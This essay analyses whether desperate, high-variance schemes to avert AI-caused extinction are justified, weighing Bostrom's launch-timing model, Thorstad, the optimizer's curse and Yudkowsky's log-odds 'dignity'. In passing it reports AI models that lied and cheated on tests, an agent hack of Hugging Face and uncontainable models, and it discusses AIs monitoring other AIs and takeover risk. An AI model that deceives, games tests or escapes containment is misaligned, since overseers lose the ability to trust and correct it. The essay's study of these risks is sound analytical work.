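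For those who care only about reducing suffering, the threshold can be even lower. Tomasik offers a deliberately crude calculation. Suppose that on its present course the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, so a chance above one in a million that its goals get reversed would outweigh the benefit.

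A large *k* can also favour a gamble. If the AI that is about to kill everyone would go on to create suffering minds, a successful rescue would prevent that suffering as well as extinction. But when *k* is large, whether to gamble depends on differences in probability of a tiny fraction of a percentage point, which nobody knows how to estimate.

### Whose good counts

The value of survival also depends on who benefits. Suppose a scheme adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival, and survival would give each person now alive another 40 years on average. That is an average gain of 0.4 years, but the scheme also has a 10 percent chance of bringing the catastrophe forward by five years, an average loss of 0.5 years. Each person now alive therefore loses about five weeks on average, so the scheme isn't worthwhile for them.

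It would break even if survival were worth 50 years of life per person, so a 20-year-old with 60 years to gain might reasonably favour it, while a 70-year-old with 15 years to gain would oppose it.

Someone who also counts future generations may approve of the scheme. If survival let humanity continue for just another thousand years at its present size, each percentage point added to the chance of survival would be worth ten years of life per person now alive, twenty times the loss. But that person must also count the misery of future generations, so even a small added chance of lasting misery could lead them to reject the scheme.

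### Ageing

Survival might be worth far more than 40 years to people now alive if a superintelligence cured ageing. This suggests an argument from desperation for individuals, that everyone alive will die anyway and so has little to lose by gambling on an AI that might prevent their deaths. Humanity has more to lose. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that people die at different times and new generations replace them, so a species of mortals can carry on indefinitely.

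Bostrom works out the case for gambling while counting only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch lengthens the average life when

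(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discounted future years at 3 percent annually, the medium rate in Bostrom's models, it would be 44 percent even with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

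Adding up years of life has a further problem. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 people out of 100 if the other three could then live 1,400 years each, because 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 the hundred would otherwise live in total. Some of the hundred might accept those odds for themselves, but few would want somebody else to make that choice for them.

This calculation doesn't support launching superintelligence now for someone who is nearly certain it would kill everyone. At a risk of 99.5 percent, launching now would leave people an average of seven years each instead of 40. Waiting could be much better if safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's basic timing model assumes that it does so by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 99 percent and halves every year, the best time to launch is after about five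 years, when the risk is about 3 percent. If it falls by only 10 percent a year, the best time is after about 16 years, when the risk is 19 percent.

He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore advises developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests.

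People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, so on this reckoning they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. But a launch would endanger everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, which is especially worrying if rival laboratories can each take the gamble. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so his life expectancy gives him more reason than most people to be impatient, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

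Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but counting them could easily reverse his conclusion. A 97 percent risk of extinction looks acceptable only if it doesn't matter whether anyone lives after the people now alive. In 2003 he argued that, if future people count, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk.

### Does high risk make rescue less valuable?

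The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make preventing it less important, even though prevention seems enormously important once we count future generations, and more so the likelier extinction is.

Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in each century. If it survives this century, it gains *v*. It also has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving the next and gaining *v* again, a (1 − *r*)² chance of surviving the one after that, and so on. The whole series adds up to *v*/*r*. Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*, so the action is worth

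*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, and removing it completely is worth one century, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, the action is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel out.

A desperate actor will usually be thinking about reducing the risk of extinction by percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth a century of human survival if the risk in every century is 1 percent, five years if it is 20 percent, and about one year if it is 99 percent. A year of life for all of humanity is still a great deal, and is small only compared with the astronomical values some philosophers attach to preventing extinction.

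Thorstad also considers that later centuries may be more valuable than this one. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and nearly 50,000 times when it is 0.2 percent. Growth therefore raises the value of prevention much less for a pessimist than for an optimist. If value stays constant, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20 percent.

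The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", which a civilisation survives by learning to limit the use of its technology. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected survival. If the perils last for fifty centuries, the same cut adds only a tenth of a century.

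When extinction is nearly certain, how long the danger lasts matters even more. Suppose the risk is 99 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every century after that. Raising this century's chance of survival by one percentage point then adds about 1,000 years to the expected future. The same increase adds about 11 years if the 99 percent risk lasts for two centuries, and about one year if the risk never drops.

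Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall far enough. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology could be more dangerous still. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural existential risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risks of every kind. A system for deflecting asteroids might even do harm, since someone could use it to steer one towards the Earth. But Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, as too large a subject for one paper. Many of those most afraid of AI expect it either to kill everyone or, if it goes well, to protect humanity from most other threats, so they have little reason to conclude from his model that survival is worth less.

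He suggests spending less on survival when the danger won't pass. Someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a single weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, should spend heavily on getting through it. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the remaining time as happy as possible.

### The paradox of doom

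The risk of extinction can also make people less willing to invest in the future. In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person has a probability *m* of dying in any given period, and humanity has a probability *M* of going extinct. Selfish people may not live to enjoy a benefit one period away, so they multiply its value by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), discounting for their own death and for human extinction in the same way.

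People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore *m*, provided births keep up with deaths, since someone in the family will still enjoy the benefit. But extinction would kill their descendants too, so these people still multiply by 1 − *M*. A benefit 30 years away keeps 74 percent of its value if the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, and 21 percent if the risk is 5 percent a year.

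Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. They argue that people who learn of the danger become less patient and invest less in reducing it, which makes extinction even more likely. The result is theoretical, and they give no data on whether people who become more worried about extinction behave this way.

They allow one exception, which is that people who believe a measure will reduce the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time. This exception is broad, because people seldom pay for prevention unless they expect it to work. The paradox applies most clearly to slow, general investments, such as training scientists who will be useful in 30 years, and to people who think nothing will help. Those people accept premises 1 and 2 of the argument from desperation, and under the model they have a reason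 to enjoy the present rather than gamble. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, which fits the model, but he still campaigns for treaties because he thinks they could work.

In a second paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to make advanced AI safer. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If the risk could not be brought to zero, the planner might decide not to build AI capable of replacing all human labour, despite the enormous wealth it could create. The planner would accept the risk only if extra wealth could raise welfare without limit, and even then would pay heavily to reduce it. This planner knows that spending will make AI safer, which people who have given up on prevention do not.

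## How errors in the estimates change the answer

An actor who gives humanity a 1 percent chance of survival may have reached that figure through a faulty argument, and may also be wrong about the scheme that is supposed to help. Both kinds of error usually weaken the case for gambling.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied the opposite mistake, which is to trust a calculation that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the formula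 is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The three point out that it works in both directions. Doubt about an argument raises a tiny estimate and lowers a very high one.

Suppose a forecast puts humanity's chance of survival at 1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the forecast is badly wrong and the true figure is 50 percent. The overall chance of survival is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 percent. About 85 percent of that total comes from the possibility that the forecast is wrong.

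An actor has to judge a gamble mainly by what it would do if the danger were milder than it looks. If the forecast is 90 percent likely to be right, a scheme that raises survival from 1 to 2 percent in that case adds 0.9 points to the overall chance of survival. But if the scheme also lowers survival from 50 to 40 percent when the forecast is wrong, it subtracts 1 point and does more harm than good. For example, a government that expects a pandemic to kill everyone might turn every vaccine factory over to one untested vaccine. It loses little if ordinary vaccines were useless anyway, but it may have given up an effective vaccine if they would have worked.

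Ten percent is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to be right for the argument to be sound. Even calculations are often wrong. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results. If the theory, the model and the calculations were each 95 percent reliable, the argument would have an 86 percent chance of being sound. Arguments about superintelligence also lack a settled theory. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the chance of a flaw isn't the same as the chance that humanity is safe.

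### How confident in doom a gambler must be

Suppose an actor thinks humanity is in one of two places on the success curve. It is either doomed, at −5, with a 0.67 percent chance of survival, or fairly safe, at +3, with a 95.3 percent chance. The earlier gamble, which is equally likely to move humanity up or down by 2, adds 1.7 percentage points of survival in the doomed world and subtracts 9.0 in the safe one. If *q* is the actor's confidence in doom, the gamble pays when

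1.75*q* > 9.04(1 − *q*)

so the actor has to be at least 84 percent confident. At 90 percent confidence, the gamble gains 0.7 points on average. At 80 percent, it loses 0.4.

The threshold moves with the size of the gamble and with how safe the hopeful world is:

| Chance of survival in the hopeful world | Gamble of 1 | Gamble of 2 | Gamble of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | any | any |
| 73% | 92% | 87% | 62% |
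| 88% | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| 95% | 86% | 84% | 71% |
| 99.3% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the hopeful world offers only an even chance of survival, the gamble doesn't lower that chance on average, so any confidence in doom is enough to justify it. At 99.3 percent, humanity is so safe that the gamble lowers the average chance of survival only as much as it raises it in the doomed world. The gamble does most harm between these extremes, where humanity's prospects are good but not secure. Larger gambles need less confidence in doom, because a step of 4 from −5 would raise the chance of survival to 27 percent. However, an actor also has to find a gamble that large with even odds.

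The gamble is harder to justify if the doomed world is more hopeless. At −7, where the chance of survival is 0.09 percent, the gamble of 2 adds only a quarter of a percentage point. The actor would have to be 97 percent confident that the world is doomed to take it, because so little is at stake in the doomed world.

This also means that an overall probability of survival isn't enough to decide whether to gamble. An actor exactly at the 84 percent threshold puts humanity's overall chance of survival at about 16 percent and gains nothing from the gamble. For an actor who is sure that humanity's position on the curve corresponds to 16 percent, the same gamble would raise the chance to 30 percent.

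Waiting can help a lot if there is time to find out whether the situation is as bad as it looks. An actor who is 80 percent confident in doom loses by gambling at once, but gains 1.4 points on average by waiting and gambling only if the pessimistic view proves correct.

### Success without dignity

Karnofsky has made the main case that humanity could survive AI without a worked-out plan, in "Success without dignity", a reply to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. By July 2025 he was more hopeful. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave humanity roughly a 50 percent chance of a good outcome if it remains reckless, though he rated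 its handling of AI close to 0 out of 10.

His scenario begins with AIs that are about as capable as people and have faults, though not necessarily a drive to seize power. Many people would like to run the world, but most of them follow the rules because they have no way to take over. Fairly simple measures might therefore get useful work out of imperfect AIs. Companies could use some AIs to monitor others, search for situations in which an AI misbehaves and train it not to, and study its internal workings.

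Companies would then put enormous numbers of these AIs to work before anyone built a superintelligence. In a few months, the AIs might do thousands or even millions of person-years of research on alignment, measuring the danger and enforcing agreements between rivals. Not every company would have to behave well, because he expects the good side to win if it has most of the resources, much as police usually keep order although criminals have fewer restraints.

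Karnofsky cites COVID-19 as a precedent. He thinks much of the policy response was useless or harmful, but researchers quickly produced a vaccine that greatly reduced the danger. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that humanity would have to get past several dangers in turn, including human power grabs and misuse of AI. Karnofsky answered that the dangers are linked, since AIs that helped with one could help with the others.

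The scenario is a sketch, and it is much better evidence that survival is possible than that the odds of it are even. Karnofsky also has a large financial interest in the subject, because he works at Anthropic and his wife is its president and a co-founder. But his argument weakens the case for a desperate gamble even if the odds are worse than even. If he is right, modest improvements in research, security and regulation all help, and so does a good reputation with officials and the public, which a wild scheme could easily destroy.

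### The pessimists' answer

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin above 90 percent. He complained that people thought he was predicting one specific course of events. He thought most possible outcomes were ruin and that humanity had to steer a narrow course to avoid it.

Yudkowsky argues that if pessimists like him have misunderstood AI, the truth may well be worse than they think. He compares this to rocketry, where an engineer's misunderstanding is more likely to make the rocket explode earlier than expected, in a way nobody foresaw, than to get it to the right place on half the fuel.

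This is a good reply to anyone who treats every possible error as a reason for hope. If a forecast of doom has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but only one error in ten would put humanity in the safe world, that world has a probability of 1 percent and the gamble of 2 is clearly worth taking. Even so, the rare helpful errors supply about half of humanity's remaining chance of survival in this example. When a forecast gives humanity a 1 percent chance, correcting an error can lower that figure by at most one point but might raise it by 94.

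Karnofsky disputes the comparison with rockets. As he understands the pessimists, they expect a capable AI to optimise the world ruthlessly for something, so that a slight error in its goals kills everyone. He says he has tried hard to understand why they expect this and failed. People are intelligent without optimising so ruthlessly. They have a jumble of drives, some of them ugly, and still do useful work. So how many errors in the estimates would be helpful depends on whether advanced AIs will resemble single-minded optimisers or people.

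### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky argues that AI is taking longer to get from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein than Bostrom and others forecast. Their charts showed it happening almost at once. He says AI passed the lower level by about 2023, and by mid-2025 researchers had had two and a half years to study systems clever enough to be interesting but too weak to take over. Those systems often cheated on programming tasks, but researchers who looked for AIs trying to gather money or set up copies of themselves found little. He thinks the difference arose because companies mostly trained their AIs on short tasks, where faking a result can help an AI succeed but accumulating power doesn't.

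Several researchers inside the industry took a similar view. Jan Leike, of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looked solvable, although early models trained heavily by trial and error had lied and cheated on tests. An Anthropic colleague's essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, nevertheless described most current language models as "pretty well aligned". In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argued that more capable models were also better aligned, but that the improvement was too small to match the higher stakes. Leike also argues, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that companies can improve their safeguards step by step because the models improve that way too, but Yudkowsky still doubts there is enough time.

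Critics of this optimism point out that companies train away whatever misbehaviour they can see, so the models would look better over time whether or not they were. Good behaviour is reassuring only to the extent that it is more likely in the safe world than in the doomed one. Someone who was 90 percent confident in doom should stay at 90 if good behaviour is equally likely in both worlds, but drop to 82 percent if it is twice as likely in the safe one. That is just below the threshold for the gamble of 2.

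The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the insiders' accounts of models they could not contain cast doubt on the claim that simple measures will control AIs of roughly human ability. Both are much closer to what researchers looked for in 2025 and did not find. But people noticed, and Karnofsky's hopeful scenario includes warnings that arrive in time for a response. The evidence justifies alarm, but it is too mixed to support 84 percent confidence that survival is nearly impossible.

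### The scheme that looks best

Even an actor who is right about the danger has to pick a scheme, and premise 5 assumes that the actor can recognise a helpful one. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* showed why this is difficult, using boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels could be wrong by up to about 20, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

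Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one that has been overestimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this effect. Muehlhauser quotes figures for a case where every option is worth zero and the typical estimation error is 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average when there are three options, and by about 2 when there are thirty.

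The remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what is typical for options of its kind:

expected true effect = typical effect + *w* × (estimate − typical effect)

where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), *s* is the spread of true effects and *e* the spread of errors. Suppose bold schemes for saving humanity lower its position on the success curve by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that estimates of their effects have a standard error of 3. The best-looking of about fifty such schemes will seem to raise humanity's position by 6. Here *w* is 0.1, so the expected true effect is −1 + 0.1 × 7, or −0.3. The scheme that looks so good will probably do harm, and it would have to look like +9 before its expected effect reached zero.

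A desperate actor could reply that the scheme's true effect is still uncertain, and that at −5 this uncertainty improves the odds. With it included, the scheme would raise the chance of survival from 0.67 to 0.77 percent. But in the safe world at +3, the scheme would lower the chance of survival by about 4 percentage points, so the actor would need to be almost 98 percent confident of being at −5 rather than +3 to justify trying it.

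The result also depends on the assumption that a typical bold scheme does harm. If the typical effect were zero, the same scheme would have an expected effect of +0.6. Nobody has a record of past attempts to prevent extinction that could be used to calculate the average, and readers of Muehlhauser's essay rightly asked where such an assumption should come from. Better information helps whatever average is assumed. If a trial halved the error to 1.5 and the estimate were still +6, the scheme's expected effect would rise from −0.3 to about +1.2.

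The curse makes speculative schemes especially likely to be chosen. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among thirty charities, half with solid evidence and half speculative. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

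A very high estimate can be a bad sign when some estimates are much less reliable than others and nobody knows which, as a commenter suggests in *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*. Suppose half the estimates of those bold schemes have a standard error of 1 and half have a standard error of 6. A scheme estimated at +1 then has an expected effect of about −0.35, while one estimated at +6 has an expected effect of −0.8, because an estimate that high almost certainly came from the unreliable half.

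People who rank threats to humanity can fall for the same illusion, which would weaken premise 1. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the same blogger, titotal (2026), simulated people ranking 100 threats, with estimates that were within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. In the median run, they overestimated the top threat by a factor of 60,000. The blogger stresses how uncertain this is, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that only about one threat in 100,000 has a true probability of extinction above 1 percent. Anyone who accepts that assumption has largely rejected premise 1 already. Still, the simulation shows that a threat's place at the top of a list is weak evidence that its estimate is accurate.

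### Yudkowsky's discount

Yudkowsky applies a much harsher correction to schemes for surviving AI. He says that if a scheme in a complicated and untested domain seems to have a 40 percent chance of working, it really has none. One that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50 percent chance. If "certain" means 99 percent and "none" means a little under 1 percent, both corrections divide the odds of success by about 100.

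His reasons are that AI is an unprecedented experiment, that powerful forces will work against the designers, that the target is small, and that nobody can test the whole system before depending on it. A discount this large would be right if, for example, a scheme's inventor had missed six obstacles, each with an even chance of stopping it. That would reduce 40 percent to 0.6 percent. Inventors do miss things, and a desperate search is likely to turn up a scheme whose flaws are hard to see.

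But rocket engineers, Yudkowsky's own example, succeeded by testing prototypes that blew up and fixing what went wrong. The discount is plausible for a scheme that has to work the first time, but far too large for one that people can try on a small scale and repair. It might also apply to his own forecast of doom, which concerns the same untested domain. Dividing the odds behind a 99.5 percent forecast by 100 would leave 67 percent. Yudkowsky could answer that the discount applies only to success, because success needs many things to go right and failure needs no plan. That answer is sound only if the target is small, which Karnofsky denies.

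A much milder discount is enough to rule out many desperate gambles. From −5, a gamble of 2 needs a one in eight chance of success to break even. One that seems 40 percent likely to succeed is well above that rate, but it falls below it if its inventor has overestimated the odds by a factor of five. For comparison, GiveWell divides the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by nearly eight because the evidence that they raise incomes comes largely from a single experiment. Most schemes for preventing extinction aren't supported by even one experiment. A scheme that would do no harm if it failed would still be worth trying, even after Yudkowsky's full discount, provided it didn't use up money and people that could do more good elsewhere.

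## Log odds, "dignity" and betting on one unlikely assumption

Yudkowsky proposed his discount in "Death with Dignity" (1 April 2022), the post that Ladish answered with his advice about outs. Most of the post is advice on how to think when the odds look hopeless, though readers remember it for its gloom.

### The post

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it had not, and he didn't expect anyone else to solve it in time. He thought researchers who study the internal workings of AI systems might one day warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the company would carry on because its rivals were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

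People who believe extinction is nearly certain may stop trying, because doubling a chance of almost zero still leaves almost zero. Yudkowsky suggested that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", which he defined as raising its log odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of dignity, however tiny the chance was. One defender of the idea explained that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to have no chance of success. For example, a company that ignores a clear warning dies with more dignity than one that never looked for warnings.

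A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the post contained only two jokes: the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and the last answer, which assured a nervous questioner that it was all an April Fool's prank. But not all of MIRI's researchers were as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Of the five who had answered a survey about a year earlier, two put the chance of disaster above 95 percent, and the other three put it between 66 and 70 percent.

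Yudkowsky's main advice was to keep basing one's thinking on what one believes is true. He thought that if humanity survives, it will be because the pessimists are wrong about something in a way nobody predicted. People will be able to use that luck only if they have kept an accurate view of everything else and built up skills, resources and trust. He opposed lying and other breaches of ethics for similar reasons.

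### What a bit measures

In base 2, the log odds of survival are

log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the chance of survival. Each extra bit doubles the odds, but its effect on the chance of survival depends on where humanity starts:

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
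| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.58 bits of log odds, less than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But the first increase adds a hundred times as much probability. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800 million lives on average, compared with 8 million for the second.

Bits are most useful when people disagree about the danger. One commenter on the post imagined a breakthrough in alignment research that leads an optimist to lower the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent, and Yudkowsky to lower it from 99 to 98. The optimist thinks the breakthrough has halved the risk, while Yudkowsky thinks it has hardly changed it. Measured in bits, their estimates of the improvement are close, at 1.2 and 1.0. Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark, where learning the first digit is worth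 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten.

The agreement is exact if survival follows the success curve. Suppose humanity survives if its safety research reaches some quality *T*. The expected quality is *m*, and the uncertainty about it has the S-shaped form, with spread *b*. Then, in natural logarithms,

log odds of survival = (*m* − *T*)/*b*

Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*b* whatever the value of *T*, so people who disagree about how much research is needed can agree about how much a project contributes.

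This depends on the shape of the curve. With the threshold model's bell curve, an improvement of one standard deviation adds 6.8 bits of log odds for a world that starts five standard deviations short, but only 2.4 bits for a world that starts one short. Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, points out that statisticians use log odds mostly because the mathematics is convenient, which is no evidence that real dangers fit that scale. He wants a scale on which every step towards safety deserves the same spending, and doubts that log odds provide one.

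A third commenter imagined two survivors of a plane crash swimming west towards a shore. They disagree about how far away the shore is, but they can agree on how far they have swum. Knowing the distance swum is enough if swimming is their only option. If they could also stay with the wreckage and wait for a ship, they would need to know whether the shore was one mile away or a thousand.

### Several dangers at once

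Small gains can matter more than they seem to when humanity has to survive several dangers. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) consider two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Its chance of surviving both is 1.6 percent. Raising the 4 percent to 9 increases that chance to 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 percent to 80 increases it only to 3.2 percent. The five-point gain helps more because it multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, while the forty-point gain only doubles it.

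Someone who counted bits of log odds for each danger separately would choose wrongly here, because the smaller gain is worth 1.2 bits and the larger one 2.6. The right score is the logarithm of the probability rather than of the odds. The two are nearly the same for tiny probabilities, so a pessimist can say that doubling the chance of any one thing humanity needs is worth about one bit.

In experiments, Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers. On average, people spread the money too evenly and spent too little on the dangers humanity was least likely to survive. They made the same mistake when the instructions stressed the chances of survival. People may therefore neglect a danger because it looks hopeless, even when work on it would do the most good.

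### When log odds mislead

An actor who doesn't know how bad the situation is can go badly wrong by maximising log odds. Suppose an actor is 90 percent sure that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of survival, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the figure is 50 percent. One project would raise survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent in the bad case, and another would raise it from 50 to 60 percent in the good case. On average, the first project raises the log odds of survival by 0.9 bits and the second by 0.06, so maximising log odds favours the first. But the first adds only 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the second adds 1 point.

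The actor can avoid the mistake by averaging the probabilities before converting them to bits. Humanity's overall chance of survival is 5.1 percent. The first project would raise it to 5.2 percent and the second to 6.1 percent, so the second project is better by either measure.

Averaging log odds can also make ignorance look valuable, as another commenter noticed. If a coin flip decides whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 or 1 percent, the overall chance is 0.55 percent, which is better than a fixed 0.5 percent. But averaging the two log odds gives the equivalent of only 0.32 percent, so someone maximising that average would prefer the fixed 0.5 percent. Finding out how the coin landed would lower this person's log odds by 0.8 bits on average, although it would do humanity no harm. They might refuse to run a safety test for the same reason.

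Yudkowsky replied that in the long run only the probability of survival matters, and that bits are a guide for the short run. He gave the example of a gambler who expects to keep betting. A bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling her money and a 49 percent chance of bankrupting her is profitable on average, but if she took it ten times she would almost certainly go bankrupt. She does better to stake a fraction of her money and build up gradually. Similarly, if humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 percent, one extra bit adds only 0.1 percentage points, but ten bits raise the chance to about 50 percent.

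This is a good reason not to dismiss a small improvement when many more are likely to follow. But someone who expected ten more bits should already give humanity much more than a 0.1 percent chance, and Yudkowsky expected only "a few more". Four bits would raise the chance from 0.1 to 1.6 percent.

He didn't use log odds to decide how hard to work, either. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50 percent likely, because the success curve is steepest there. By 2022 he was taking more time off, although the same progress, measured in bits of log odds, would have been worth just as much as before.

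Bostrom's rule for such decisions is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so anyone who first settles on an overall probability for each option would choose the same action by maximising log odds. Bostrom's rule is safer because people using it aren't tempted to average log odds. Both rules treat all failures alike, so neither distinguishes extinction from outcomes that are worse.

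One reader took "dignity" to mean Bostrom's rule together with a warning about plans people invent because they can't bear to have none. His example was starting a third world war for a supposed 2 percent chance of aligning AI. He thought smaller steps could do more good, such as electing a clear-thinking president, which wouldn't solve the problem but would make a future letter from someone like Einstein more likely to work.

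### Assuming whatever would save us

The post mainly criticized one argument for risky schemes. Someone has a scheme that will work only if an unlikely assumption is true. If the assumption is false, everyone will die whatever anyone does, so the person decides to act as if it were true.

The argument is valid if survival really is impossible without the assumption. Suppose the assumption has probability *a*, and a plan has probability *s* of succeeding if the assumption is true. The plan's overall chance of success is *a* × *s*. Every rival plan's chance also includes the factor *a*, so the best plan is the one with the highest *s*, however small *a* is.

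But survival is rarely impossible even if the assumption is false. Suppose the assumption has a 1 percent chance of being true. If it is true, betting everything on it raises the chance of survival from 10 to 50 percent, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance. If it is false, ordinary work would still give a 1 percent chance of survival, and the bet gives that up, which subtracts 0.99 points. The bet helps only if the chance of survival when the assumption is false is below about 0.4 percent, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to know whether it is.

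People also seldom stop at one assumption. A campaigner might assume that AI will advance slowly, that the companies will cooperate, that governments will agree on a treaty, that they will enforce it and that research will succeed in the time gained. If each assumption independently has a 20 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.03 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that even if such a bet were ever justified, a person could make exactly one, and that people who think this way don't keep count.

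He added that surviving worlds rarely contain the particular miracle somebody had bet on. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 5 percent, spread equally over a hundred unlikely developments. A group that prepares for just one of them can use at most 0.05 percentage points of that chance, while a skilled and trusted research team that could exploit any of ten could use 0.5.

Part of the argument is still sound. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work for anyone to survive. Most successful plans need several things to go right, and a person can work on one of them while doubting the rest. Suppose survival requires a treaty, a way to verify that countries obey it, and a technical solution, each with an independent 10 percent chance, so that humanity's chance is 0.1 percent. An engineer who raises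 the chance of a verification method to 20 percent doubles humanity's chance, even if she doesn't believe that anyone will sign the treaty.

If she forgot the other two requirements, she would wrongly think she had added 10 percentage points instead of 0.1, and saved 800 million lives on average instead of 8 million. She might then accept terrible side effects for the sake of the larger number.

### Playing to outs

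Ladish's advice came out of a discussion of Yudkowsky's post, during which Eli Rose brought up a strategy from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if she tries to limit her losses, so she should play for her outs instead.

Ladish regards his strategy as identical to Yudkowsky's and says only the motivation differs, although his sounds like the betting on miracles that Yudkowsky warned against. "Dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. A losing card player can stay alert and engaged without pretending that she will probably win. Ladish also worried about morale, because a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure were discouraging.

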